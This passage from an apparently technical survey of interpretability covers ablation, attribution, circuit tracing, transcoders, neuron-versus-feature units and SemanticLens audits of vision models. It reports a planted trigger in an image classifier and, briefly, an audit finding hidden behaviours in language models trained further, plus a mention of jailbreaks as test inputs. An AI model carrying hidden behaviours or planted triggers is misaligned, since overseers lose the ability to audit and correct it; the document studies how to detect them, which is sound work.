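Suppose two components have values a₁ = a₂ = 1 and the output is y = min(a₁ + a₂, 1), which equals 1. Removing either component alone leaves the output at 1, so neither single ablation shows an effect, but removing both reduces the output to 0. The first-order estimate also shows no effect for either component, because the output's slope with respect to each is zero at this point.

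Shapley values, which come from game theory, avoid this by averaging each component's contribution over all the orders in which one could add the components. If the first component comes first, it raises the output from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing. In the other order, the second contributes the whole increase. Each has a Shapley value of 1/2, and together they account for the whole output. As Zhang and colleagues note, the exact calculation requires considering every subset of components, which is infeasible for thousands of them.

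The opposite error occurs when an output needs both components. If y = min(a₁, a₂) and both activations are 1, removing either one reduces the output from 1 to 0. The effects of the two single ablations then add up to 2, twice the actual output.

A validator needs to know what deleting a component does to the output, and even an exact Shapley value may not show this. Each component's Shapley value is 1/2 in the first example and also in y = (a₁ + a₂)/2, but deleting one component changes nothing in the first case and halves the output in the second, where each component matters separately. Attribution methods can also give different answers. For y = min(a₁, a₂) with a₁ = 1 and a₂ = 3, integrated gradients give all the credit to a₁, the component that limits the output, while Shapley values split it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer to the other is somewhat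 subjective.

### Learning from many joint ablations

Shah and colleagues approach the problem as one of prediction. Their method, COAR (component attribution via regression), removes a random set of components, records the output, and repeats this many times. It then fits a linear model that predicts the output from the list of components left in place:

f(x, without set C) ≈ b + sum of wⱼ over all components j not in C

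The weight wⱼ is the component's score for that input, and b is a constant. The output is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, so it is positive when the prediction is correct.

For ResNet-50, COAR fits a linear model to the results of 100,000 ablations, each of a random 5% of the 22,720 filters. On new random sets, its predictions had an average correlation of 0.65 with the true outputs. The best of four alternatives, adding up the effects of single ablations, reached 0.34, and two adaptations of integrated gradients did worse. Squaring the correlations gives the share of the variation that a linear prediction captures, about 42% for COAR and 12% for the summed effects. Effects measured one at a time thus poorly predict what happens when more than a thousand filters are ablated together, and even COAR misses more than half of the variation.

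COAR does not fully solve the problem of redundancy either. In the example y = min(a₁ + a₂, 1), removing one component changes the output only if the other is also removed. If each is removed independently with probability q, the fitted weight for each is q. When q is 5%, a component in a redundant pair gets a weight of 0.05, although the pair controls the whole output. Removing more components at a time would raise the weight, but it would also push the network further from its normal operation.

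The scores are still good enough to repair some faults. Shah and colleagues planted a blue square in half of the "airplane" pictures in a training set. The resulting classifier was 89% accurate on ordinary test pictures and 37% accurate once they added the square. They used COAR on ten pairs of pictures, with and without the square, to identify 25 components, about 1% of the total. Ablating these components raised accuracy on pictures with the square to 84% and changed accuracy on the others by no more than a percentage point. This resembles the horse tag problem, except that the researchers knew about the square and could supply the pairs.

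### Compensation in real networks

Redundancy is common in trained networks. When Achtibat and colleagues ablated the 20 filters most relevant to the watermark, one after another, the network still recognised the safe because it had other evidence for the class. The result was reassuring about the prediction, but it did not mean that the network ignored the watermark.

In language models, other components can appear to actively compensate for an ablated one. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes experiments on factual recall in which ablating one attention layer increased the effect of another. This makes it unclear whether to credit the component that has the effect in the intact network or the one that takes over after an ablation.

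*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) also found this compensation when single attention heads were ablated rather than whole layers, and on text like the models' training data rather than questions about facts. The compensation was imperfect and noisy, and its size varied from head to head, so an examiner cannot correct for it by multiplying every measured effect by the same factor.

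*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (October 2026) argues that heads that seem to compensate for an ablation were already opposing the ablated head in the intact model, so nothing is repairing itself. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one head adds 4 to the logit of the right name and a second head, which responds to the first, subtracts 1.5. Ablating the first head also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by 2.5 instead of 4. The second head appears to compensate only because it has stopped subtracting. The paper reports that, in the name task, all seven heads that followed its predicted pattern were counterweights of this kind.

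A true backup can take over a forbidden function after a repair, so the examiner has to find and remove it too, whereas a counterweight carries no copy of the function. In either case, a small effect in a single ablation is weak evidence that a component is harmless. Ablating suspected partners together is a better test.

### Does a component have the same effect every time?

All these scores describe one input at a time. A general description, such as "promotes the name John", holds only if the effect is similar across inputs. Hoang and colleagues tested whether this is true of SAE features with a procedure they call Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis.

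The experiment used Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, and three types of SAE that differ in how they keep most features at zero. Each SAE had about 65,000 features and reconstructed the activations after layer 12. For each feature under study, the team took up to 64 contexts in which it was active and ran the rest of the model twice on each, first from the complete SAE reconstruction and then from the reconstruction without the feature. Starting from the reconstruction both times keeps the SAE's own error out of the comparison. The result is a change in the logit of every token in the vocabulary.

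At layer 12, removing a feature always changes the activations along the same direction, and only the size of the change varies. Later layers can turn this into different changes in the output, so inferring a feature's effect from its direction alone can mislead. To measure how consistent the output changes were, Hoang and colleagues scaled each context's list of changes to length 1 and averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs of contexts. The similarity is 1 for lists that point the same way, 0 for unrelated lists and −1 for opposites. An average of at least 0.80 counted as one shared direction. For features below 0.80, they looked for weaker patterns, such as two opposite directions, several clusters, or effects confined to a few dimensions.

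They expected the answer to depend on what a feature does, and borrowed the terms "value" and "pointer" from programming. A value-like feature represents fixed information, such as the country a city belongs to. A pointer-like feature supports an operation on whatever is in the prompt, such as copying an earlier word.

They found value-like features by using the prompts about cities to search for a small set of features that could change the country in the answer without changing other facts, such as the language. For pointer-like features, they used four tasks: copying a token from a random sequence, matching random words to labels, applying rules about made-up creatures, and translating words. The translation task is a mixed case because it also draws on stored vocabulary. A feature qualified if it was active on at least 90% of a task's examples and passed a similar test across groups of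 prompts.

In one type of SAE, ablating the nine pointer-like features for the word-matching task together reduced accuracy from 100% to 18.4% on examples that the intact model had answered correctly. Ablating nine other features with similar activity left it at 93.6% on average. Across all combinations of task and SAE, ablating the pointer-like features reduced accuracy by 4.3 to 82.1 percentage points, always more than the average fall for the comparison features.

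The table shows how many features had consistent effects. "ReLU", "TopK" and "Matryoshka" are the three types of SAE, and the last column combines them. Percentages are out of the features with at least eight measurable effects.

| | Value-like, ReLU | Value-like, TopK | Value-like, Matryoshka | Pointer-like, all types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | 12,900 | 2,828 | 3,654 | 239 |
| Enough measurable effects | 7,715 | 1,167 | 1,750 | 239 |
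| One shared direction | 5 (0.06%) | 14 (1.2%) | 6 (0.3%) | 3 (1.3%) |
| A few dimensions | 1,078 (14.0%) | 424 (36.3%) | 530 (30.3%) | 3 (1.3%) |
| Opposite directions or clusters | 12 (0.2%) | 11 (0.9%) | 3 (0.2%) | 0 |
| None of these patterns | 6,620 (85.8%) | 718 (61.5%) | 1,211 (69.2%) | 233 (97.5%) |

Hardly any pointer-like or value-like features had effects that kept one direction. The effects of value-like features more often stayed within a few dimensions, so their influence on the output varied within limits. The 239 pointer-like cases count a feature once for each task that selected it, so there are fewer than 239 distinct pointer-like features.

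Of the 233 pointer-like cases in the last row, Hoang and colleagues classed only 74 as diffuse or high-dimensional. The other 159 met neither the criteria for a pattern nor those for a diffuse effect. The threshold of 0.80 is also strict, so a feature whose effects had an average similarity of 0.6 would fail even though it pushed the output in broadly the same direction. And since the comparison covers the whole vocabulary, a feature could reliably lower the logit of "France" and still fail because its effects on other tokens varied. The experiment used one layer of one small model, and each ablation removed a single feature, so compensation in later layers may account for some of the variation.

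Even so, a feature with a clear input-level label and a measurable effect may not reliably control one particular output. The neuron for "John" had the same effect in two very different contexts, but few of these features would have a consistent effect across dozens of contexts. This variation makes sense for pointer-like features. A feature that helps to copy a word should promote "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another, so no fixed list of tokens describes what it does. A description has to identify which earlier components supply the word and which later ones use it.

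## Model level: how components connect, and which units to study

To find out which earlier components supply a word and which later ones use it, an examiner has to look at the weights. In a transformer, components in different layers affect one another through the running list of numbers for each token. An active component s adds a fixed list of numbers dₛ, its output direction, to the running list, scaled by its activation aₛ. A later component t multiplies the running list by its own input weights eₜ, entry by entry, and adds up the products. The direct contribution of s to t's sum is therefore

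A(s→t) = aₛ · (dₛ · eₜ)

If dₛ = (1, 0, 2) and eₜ = (3, 1, −1), the connection strength dₛ · eₜ is 3 + 0 − 2 = 1. When s has an activation of 4, it adds 4 × 1 = 4 to t's sum. The connection strength is the same for every input, so s's contribution varies only with its activation.

Connection strengths describe a component's place in the network in general, while a graph with components as nodes and contributions as edges shows what happened on one input. The edges can also be the shares of relevance that relevance propagation passes from one unit to another.

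### Circuit tracing

SAE features are hard to connect in this way. An SAE describes the activations at one point in a network, and between two such points there is usually an MLP block, the part of a transformer layer that contains its neurons. Neurons are nonlinear, so the effect of one feature on another through the block depends on the input. A transcoder avoids this problem by approximating the whole block, using the block's input to predict its output as a sum of a few active features.

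Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained a cross-layer transcoder at Anthropic. Each of its features takes its input at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Training minimises the squared error of the predicted outputs plus a penalty that keeps most features inactive:

penalty = λ · Σ tanh(c · ‖dᵢ‖ · aᵢ)

Here ‖dᵢ‖ is the combined length of feature i's output directions, and λ and c are constants. Since tanh levels off at 1, the penalty for strongly active features is close to a count of them. The team trained transcoders with up to 10 million features for a small 18-layer model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

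Replacing all the MLP blocks with the transcoder produces a replacement model. For the 18-layer model, the largest replacement predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded easy cases by using only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. Even so, a replacement whose predictions differ from the original's half the time is a poor basis for explaining a particular answer.

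The team therefore builds a local replacement model for each prompt. It adds the transcoder's error back at each layer, which preserves the original MLP outputs, as Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* also describes. It also keeps the attention patterns, which set how much each token draws on earlier ones, and the divisors that rescale the running list at their values from the prompt. With these fixed, each feature's contribution to another feature's sum is linear. The local model's output matches the original's exactly, but this is no evidence that the features are right, because the error terms would correct the output of even a useless transcoder.

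The result is an attribution graph, whose nodes are the active features, the prompt tokens, the errors and the possible output tokens. The edges are the contributions A(s→t), with the fixed attention included in the connection strengths. The edges into a feature add up to its value before the activation threshold is applied. An error node represents what the transcoder failed to reproduce at one point. It has edges to later nodes but none from earlier ones, so a path traced backwards ends there.

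About a hundred features are active per token, and even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Pruning keeps the nodes and edges with the most direct or indirect influence on the output. It typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and lowers the explained share of behaviour by 20%. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges often remain, so researchers group similar features by hand before drawing a diagram.

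In one example, the prompt is "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" and the 18-layer model completes the acronym with "DAG". The graph has three main paths, from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each leads to features that promote the word's first letter in the right position, and from there to features that promote "DAG". Other features respond to being inside an acronym that starts with N. "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect it matters mainly by changing the attention patterns, which the method holds fixed. The graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why the model moved it, so it could miss a component that does harm by redirecting attention.

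### Checking the graph by intervention

The replacement model may reach the same answer as the original model by a different mechanism, so Ameisen and colleagues test their graphs on the original. They change the activations along a feature's direction and check whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts. The changes generally matched the predictions in direction and rough pattern, with some deviations.

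A successful intervention can still mislead. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a counterexample that can be reproduced with invented numbers. Suppose a layer holds two numbers, (u, v). The first is 1 on prompts about Paris and −1 on prompts about Tokyo, but no later layer uses it. The second is always 0 in normal operation, although changing it would change the answer. To test the direction (1, 1), an examiner shifts the Paris state, (1, 0), along it until u + v equals its Tokyo value of −1. This produces (0, −1) and changes the answer, so the direction appears to encode the country. In fact, the answer changed because the intervention altered v, which the model doesn't use to distinguish the two prompts in normal operation.

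*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* uses a toy model with a known circuit to show that cross-layer transcoders can turn a chain of several steps into direct, one-step connections. The sparsity penalty encourages this. Suppose one neuron detects a wheel with a tag, and a neuron in the next layer responds by lowering the "ox" score. A faithful description needs two features, but a single cross-layer feature can produce both neurons' outputs for about half the penalty and predict the score equally well. An examiner looking for neurons to remove would then not learn that the second neuron exists.

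The same paper gives preliminary evidence that, in real language models, cross-layer transcoders and ordinary transcoders, which have a separate set of features for each layer, sometimes imply very different circuits for the same behaviour. Examiners can make this comparison themselves with the Circuit Tracer library, which supports both types and works with several small open models, according to Neuronpedia, an online platform for examining features.

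### WeightLens: descriptions from weights alone

An attribution graph covers one prompt, but a validator wants to know how a component behaves in general. The connection strengths between features do not depend on the prompt, so they should help, but many of them are meaningless. A model has far more features than its residual stream has dimensions, so the features' directions overlap, and two unrelated features can have a strong connection by accident. Ameisen and colleagues call this interference and reduce it by giving more weight to connections between features that are often active together, but this makes the result depend on a dataset.

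*Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) proposes WeightLens, a method that uses no dataset. It works through a transcoder's layers in order and calculates how strongly each feature connects to every token in the vocabulary and every feature in earlier layers. It keeps tokens whose connection strength is at least 4 or 4.5 standard deviations from the average, depending on the model, and earlier features whose strength is at least 3 standard deviations from it. The tokens it keeps become candidates for describing the feature, as do the tokens that describe the earlier features it keeps. WeightLens then runs each candidate through the model by itself and discards those that don't activate the feature. It can also add tokens that the feature promotes in the output, but it cannot check these in the same way.

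A feature in layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B shows why the steps are necessary. It activates on forms of "all", but the tokens with the strongest direct connections to it are "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", none of which activates it. It also has a very strong connection to a layer-18 feature whose strongest tokens are "all", "All" and "ALL". An attribution graph for the prompt "The team completed all" confirmed this link. The layer-18 feature contributed 8.03 to the layer-20 feature, nearly as much as the 8.91 from the token "all".

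The final check can also remove correct candidates. One feature in layer 3 activates in Python code that draws plots, and its weights connect it to a feature for "plots" and "plotted". WeightLens drops these words because they do not activate the layer 3 feature without surrounding code. It keeps "receptor", which does activate the feature but is unrelated to plotting.

WeightLens produced descriptions that passed the check for 58.8% of features in GPT-2 Small, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. Most of the remaining features depend on context. Activation-based descriptions of those features were also poor, so the problem is not simply that WeightLens uses weights instead of a dataset.

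Golimblevskaia and colleagues scored about 250 features per layer with an automated test that uses a language model as judge. WeightLens matched or beat activation-based descriptions on whether text written to fit the description activates the feature, and on whether the feature activates more on fitting text than on random text. It did worse on whether the feature activates *only* on fitting text, which makes sense because the method misses contexts like plotting code.

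### CircuitLens: descriptions that include the context

For features that depend on context, Golimblevskaia and colleagues introduce CircuitLens, which does need a dataset. It samples 100 activating texts per feature from across the whole range of activations. For each text, it calculates which earlier tokens contributed to the activation through attention and hides the rest. It can also let the model continue the text for up to 15 tokens and mark the ones the feature helped produce.

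The program then groups the texts by cause instead of meaning. For each text, it lists the earlier features and attention heads that contributed, then groups texts whose lists overlap, as measured by intersection over union (IoU). A language model describes each group and combines the descriptions.

The words that activated one feature in layer 12 had little in common. The earlier tokens that CircuitLens kept showed that each word referred to something already mentioned, often after "the", "this", "former" or "latter". A feature in layer 21 activates on "on" and certain verbs, which alone would suggest a feature for prepositions and verbs, but its main effect is to produce phrases such as "the basis of".

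Features had an average of 1.05 groups each in layer 0 and 4.5 in layer 7. Some groups may be variants of one mechanism, so these figures are not counts of separate meanings.

CircuitLens descriptions from 24 million tokens of text were competitive with activation-based ones from 2.3 billion tokens, and sometimes better. Far fewer of the CircuitLens descriptions were too vague for text written from them to activate the feature. But every method scored poorly on whether steering a feature changes the output as its description implies. Golimblevskaia and colleagues attribute this to redundancy among transcoder features and suggest testing groups of features. The full analysis takes about 20 GPU-hours per 1,000 features, or about 320 GPU-hours for one layer of 16,000 features.

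### Neurons, features or pieces of the weights

All these methods start from a chosen set of components, and that choice affects what an examiner can validate. A second version of the toy ox network has only two neurons, n1 and n2, which can take negative values, as gated neurons can. Its "ox" score is 2·n1 − n2. When there is no tag, its scores are the same as the original network's.

| Picture | n1 | n2 | "Ox" score |
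|---|---|---|---|
| Horns only | 1 | −1 | 3 |
| Wheel only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Horns and wheel | 2 | 0 | 4 |

Both neurons respond to both concepts, and deleting either one doesn't remove the wheel's influence while keeping that of the horns. Without n1, horns score 1 and a wheel scores −1. Without n2, horns and a wheel each score 2.

An SAE could find the directions (1, 1) for wheels and (1, −1) for horns. Each feature responds to one concept, and deleting the wheel feature leaves a score of 3 for horns and 0 for a wheel. In this example, the two features reproduce the activations exactly, which is unusual for an SAE.

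Parameter decomposition splits the weights instead of the activations. The score's two weights, (2, −1), are the sum of (0.5, 0.5) and (1.5, −1.5). On the wheel picture, (0.5, 0.5) contributes 1 and (1.5, −1.5) contributes 0. On the horns picture, they contribute 0 and 3. Each piece therefore affects the score on only one of the two pictures, and an examiner can delete it by subtracting it from the weights.

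In a larger network, a program searches for pieces that add up to the original weights, are simple, and are mostly unnecessary on any given input. The last condition rules out splitting (2, −1) into (2, 0) and (0, −1), which only separates the two neurons, because the wheel picture requires both pieces. When the pieces add up exactly, they account for all of the weights, whereas an SAE or transcoder leaves an error. But the search is demanding, and someone still has to work out what each piece does. Researchers first tried the approach on toy networks whose mechanisms they already knew.

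### The case against neurons

Anthropic (2023) argued in *Towards Monosemanticity* that neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding because many are polysemantic. For example, one neuron in the small language model it studied responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Raters scored the neurons for interpretability on a scale up to 14, and the median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it.

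The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several neurons. For example, two neurons can represent three concepts with the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). When one concept is present, the dot product of the activations with its direction is 1. The dot product with either of the other directions is −0.5, which a ReLU turns into 0. If the second and third concepts occur together, each dot product is only 0.5, so the scheme works best for concepts that rarely coincide. On this view, the choice of which concepts share a neuron is close to arbitrary, and researchers need an SAE or something similar to separate them.

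### The case for neurons

Cammarata rejects this explanation. He counts the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation separately and calls each one a pole. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, about 90% of poles had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% remained unexplained. In the two-neuron ox network, n2 is polysemantic as a neuron, but one of its poles represents wheels and the other represents horns. Separating the poles does not help with n1, which is positive for both wheels and horns.

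Cammarata also trained versions of the image network InceptionV1 over a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller networks covered broader concepts rather than combining unrelated ones, so a single car neuron covered what many specific car neurons covered in a larger network. Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures in language models to neurons gradually extending what they detect during training. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself".

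Such a history explains why two triggers share a neuron, but a validator still has to deal with both. The investigator also has a lot of freedom in constructing one, since a short chain of associations can connect many pairs of concepts. Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on what counts as one thing and how far down the range of activations one looks.

The technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports more explicit tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many blocks of neurons. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the chosen blocks' activations to zero raised the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, by only 2.9%. The team then traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped each neuron's activations by these connections.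 Most neurons had either a single group or one group that accounted for nearly all of the neuron's effect.

AI agents also wrote a description of each neuron and used it to predict the neuron's activity. The descriptions distinguished activating passages from random text with 95% accuracy, which is easier than distinguishing them from near misses. In the range where a neuron is strongly active, activations simulated from its description repaired 73% of the restorable damage from ablating it. The result supports studying neurons as units, although weak activations are harder to describe and some neurons really are polysemantic.

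Shone and Dunlap, writing for Anthropic, asked instead whether a neuron adds two unrelated concepts to the running list at the same time. They read each neuron's output direction with the J-lens, a fixed table that translates directions inside the model into words. They tested their interpretations by switching neurons off and moving outputs to other layers. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, and a neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers.

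This figure does not confirm Cammarata's 90%. The neuron for "John" responds to two subjects but adds one concept, so it is evidence against studying neurons in the test of what they respond to, and evidence for it in the test of what they add. The 1% also depends on the lens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) explain in *Circuits Updates* that the J-lens averages the slopes between a layer and the output over many token positions, some of which add a lot of noise. The lens can therefore miss a second concept or show one that isn't there.

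Researchers can also build circuits directly from neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as SAE features. On a test of subject–verb agreement, about a hundred neurons were enough to control the model's behaviour. A graph of neurons needs no error nodes for the MLP blocks because it uses their real activations.

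SAE features have weaknesses as units too. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite experiments in which SAEs trained on networks with random weights scored about as well on interpretability as SAEs trained on real models. A good average score therefore doesn't show that the features reflect anything the network learned.

### How far the new results extend

The 92.2% figure comes from a single model, and the test excluded one block that is active on every token. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous group inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. The model that Tigges and colleagues tested kept about 18% of its active neurons under their rule when the always-active block was included, compared with 7.8% when it was excluded.

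Larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total. The table covers the four families of dense models, which use all their blocks on every token.

| Family | Size in parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
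| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

This means that a near-complete account of one prediction gets longer as models grow, even if every entry in it is clear. It doesn't contradict the claim that single neurons are easy to describe. A circuit of a hundred neurons can control one grammatical choice because it doesn't have to reproduce everything else the model predicts.

The choice of texts for testing labels also matters. The BERT experiments showed that a label can look convincing on a single collection of text, and a validator most needs labels to be accurate on unusual inputs. The forum author testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks for tests on nonsense, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) and patterns that a model has to learn within the prompt.

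### When the unit changes

Suppose an examiner has validated the two-neuron ox network using SAE features, and a colleague then switches to neurons. The finding that a wheel raises the "ox" score by 1 still holds, because it is about the network's inputs and outputs. The repair also still holds, because deleting the wheel feature is the same as changing the weights from (2, −1) to (1.5, −1.5). But the label "wheel" can't be transferred to either neuron, and neither can the verdict that one feature is acceptable and the other is not, so the colleague has to explain and test the neurons from scratch.

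Switching from one SAE to another can cause the same trouble. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe two ways features fail to match concepts. In splitting, several features share one concept. In absorption, a broad feature stays inactive on some inputs because a more specialised feature covers them. For example, an SAE may have a "wheel" feature that is inactive on ox-carts because an "ox-cart" feature already accounts for their wheels. An examiner who checks only the "wheel" feature would find no effect on "ox" and wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use wheels. A validation that was sound for the old SAE can therefore fail when someone copies its labels to the nearest features in a new one.

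Some of the evidence can survive if the examiner records it in terms of the original network. An intervention that changes a feature's strength from x to x′ changes the layer's activations z to

z′ = z + (x′ − x) · d

This keeps the SAE's error in place, and anyone who has the list d can repeat the intervention without the original dictionary. If a new set of components does not predict the same result, the new explanation is wrong or incomplete, regardless of its labels.

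Neurons are practical units to study when a developer trains a model further, because each neuron keeps its position and an examiner can compare it with its earlier version. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) made this comparison in models that had acquired hidden behaviours through additional training. They found that the training reuses functions that neurons already had, and the comparison helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours. A neuron's old description is therefore a useful starting point for validating the new model, but the examiner still has to check what now activates the neuron and where its output goes.

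## Joining the levels in vision models: SemanticLens and its successors

Checking what activates each component and where its output goes is slow if a person has to look at every example. The last stage of ResNet-50 alone has 2,048 channels. SemanticLens, which Dreyer and colleagues used to find the wheel concept behind "ox", represents each channel as a list of numbers that a program can search, label and compare. The team released a preprint in January 2025, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the article on 14 August, according to the team's Berlin institute, Fraunhofer HHI (2025). The audit results are from the preprint.

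### From example pictures to a vector

SemanticLens starts with the usual maximally activating examples, the pictures with the highest average activation for a component, normally 30. It then uses concept relevance propagation to produce a heatmap for that component on each picture, and crops the picture to the area where the heatmap exceeds 1% of its highest value. For a component that detects planes, the crop may leave out much of the sky. Relevance propagation was not yet available for vision transformers, which process a picture as a sequence of tiles, so the team cropped the pictures for those models by activation.

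A second network then describes the crops. Dreyer and colleagues mostly used Mobile-CLIP, a compact relative of CLIP. This network, F, turns each crop x into a list of numbers, called an embedding. The component's vector is the average embedding of its n crops:

ϑₖ = (F(x₁) + F(x₂) + … + F(xₙ)) / n

Averaging weakens whatever differs from crop to crop, such as the background, and keeps what the crops share. It suits a component with one meaning, but if half the crops show snow and half show dogs, the average may resemble neither.

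Concept relevance propagation also supplies the relevance scores for the output level. The program measures a component's importance for a whole class by its highest relevance on any test picture. This makes it hard to overlook a component that matters only rarely, but a single unusual picture can make a component look important.

Together, these records let an examiner find the components whose vectors match a word such as "watermark", list the classes for which those components are relevant, and look up the training pictures that activate them most.

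### Searching with text

Mobile-CLIP also turns text into embeddings, so a program can compare a phrase directly with a component's vector:

score(k, t) = cos(ϑₖ, t) − cos(ϑₖ, t₀)

Here cos is the cosine similarity, t is the embedding of a phrase such as "an image of a close up of a wheel", and t₀ is the embedding of the same phrase without the concept. Subtracting the similarity to t₀ corrects for components that match almost any caption. Suppose, with invented numbers, that component A has a similarity of 0.27 to t and 0.25 to t₀, while component B has 0.24 and 0.18. A is more similar to t, but B has the higher score after the correction, 0.06 compared with 0.02.

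To label a component, the program calculates this score for every concept on a list and picks the concept with the highest score. If that score is below a threshold (0.025 in one experiment), the component stays unlabelled.

Dreyer and colleagues tried the search on a ResNet-50 that had been trained for unusually long. A search for "person" found one neuron for hijabs and another for people with dark skin. The network used the second neuron to recognise steel drums, which could make it less fair. Other searches found neurons for bioluminescence and Hamburg. The pictures that most strongly activate the Hamburg neuron show harbour scenes.

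A search can also find no matching neuron, as happened with the cattle breeds Angus and Hereford. The team takes this as a gap that more training data might fill, but that conclusion is less secure than one drawn from a successful search. The network might represent a breed with several neurons, none of which matches by itself, or Mobile-CLIP might not connect the breed's name with the animal's appearance.

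### Connecting the labelled components

The program can also build an attribution graph for a class by grouping components that have the same label, then passing relevance from components in one layer to those in the layer before. For "ox", one important neuron had the label "long fur", and the graph showed that it depended on a "grass" group in the earlier layer. The team concluded that the neuron detects long-furred animals on green grass. The connections corrected a label that was too narrow, since "long fur" alone would give an examiner no reason to suspect that the background mattered.

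The preprint gives this neuron the same layer and number (179) as one that responds to Indian people, which the labelling step had left unlabelled. Either one of the numbers is a misprint or the preprint describes one neuron in two quite different ways.

### Comparison with other frameworks

Several other frameworks join at least two levels. Concept relevance propagation (CRP) provides example pictures and relevance scores, and the examiner has to name what the examples show. CRAFT provides both for directions it extracts from a layer's activations, so the examiner has fewer units to study than the layer has neurons.

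Like SemanticLens, WWW adds labels by comparing example pictures with words in CLIP, but it uses whole pictures instead of crops and compares each one with the words separately, without averaging. MAIA is an AI agent built on a vision-language model. When an examiner asks it a question, such as what a certain neuron encodes, it chooses which tools to run and tests several hypotheses before answering.

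The table follows the comparison that Dreyer and colleagues made, so it shows the competing methods as the developers of SemanticLens see them.

| Framework | Units | Input level | Output level | Audit against stated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRP | Neurons or channels | Examples | Relevance scores | No |
| CRAFT | Extracted directions | Examples | Relevance scores | No |
| WWW | Neurons | Examples and labels | Relevance scores | No |
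| MAIA | Neurons | Examples and labels | Partial | Yes |
| SemanticLens | Neurons, possibly SAE features | Examples and labels | Relevance scores | Yes |

The comparison has no column for the model level. SemanticLens takes its connections from CRP, so its main additions are the vectors and the labels, search and audits they make possible. While an agent like MAIA can follow up a surprising result with a new experiment, SemanticLens applies the same steps to every component, which makes it easier to compare whole layers and networks.

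### Clarity and redundancy

An audit is only as good as the components' examples, so Dreyer and colleagues also measure how easy these are to interpret. A component's clarity is the average cosine similarity over all pairs of its crops. If each crop's embedding is scaled to length 1 and called uᵢ, this equals

clarity = (‖u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ‖² − n) / (n(n − 1))

With this form, the program doesn't have to compare every pair. Suppose a component has four crops, two with the embedding (1, 0) and two with (0, 1). The sum is (2, 2), whose squared length is 8, so the clarity is (8 − 4)/12 = 1/3. A low value can therefore come from two clear but unrelated meanings or from a jumble of unrelated crops. To tell these apart, the program sorts the crops into two groups, adds up the embeddings in each, and subtracts the similarity of the two sums from 1. This measure of polysemanticity is 1 when the two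 meanings are unrelated, as in the example.

Redundancy concerns a set of m components. For each one, the program finds the most similar other component, then averages these similarities:

redundancy = (1/m) · Σₖ max over j ≠ k of cos(ϑₖ, ϑⱼ)

A high value doesn't mean that an examiner can delete the duplicates, because components with similar vectors can matter to different classes. The team gives the example of zebra stripes and boarfish stripes.

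In studies with more than 200 online participants, the measures of clarity, similarity and polysemanticity correlated with human judgements at above 0.74. In one task, participants saw three sets of crops, two from the same neuron and one from another, and had to find the odd one out. They succeeded in 85.6% of cases, and a program using the embeddings did so in over 97%. However, the team kept only 59 of the 108 sets of answers from this task. It excluded participants who did little better than chance and those whose confidence did not fall as expected when the sets looked more alike. The second rule favours participants who behave as the measure predicts, so the correlations for similarity may be too high.

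Developers can use the measures to train networks that are easier to audit. A strong penalty on activations during training raised the clarity of a ResNet-34 from 45% to 60% and cut its redundancy from 84% to 45%. In one version of the older network VGG-13, the same penalty raised clarity but also slightly raised redundancy. The experiments were small, with only 26 classes.

### Auditing the "ox" class

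For an audit, somebody writes two lists of phrases for a class. Valid concepts for "ox" included "curved horns", "wide muzzle" and "large muscular body", and spurious ones included "palm tree", "cart" and "Indian person". Each component then gets two scores:

valid alignment = highest score(k, t) over the valid phrases

spurious alignment = highest score(k, t) over the spurious phrases

Ideally, every component relevant to the class has a positive valid alignment and a negative spurious alignment. A component that matches neither list needs a closer look, because it may represent something the examiner did not think of.

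The team removed components whose relevance never reached 2.8% on the test pictures. Some of the remaining components matched horns and rough fur, but others matched palm trees, carts and Indian people, because many photographs of oxen in the training data show farmers at work.

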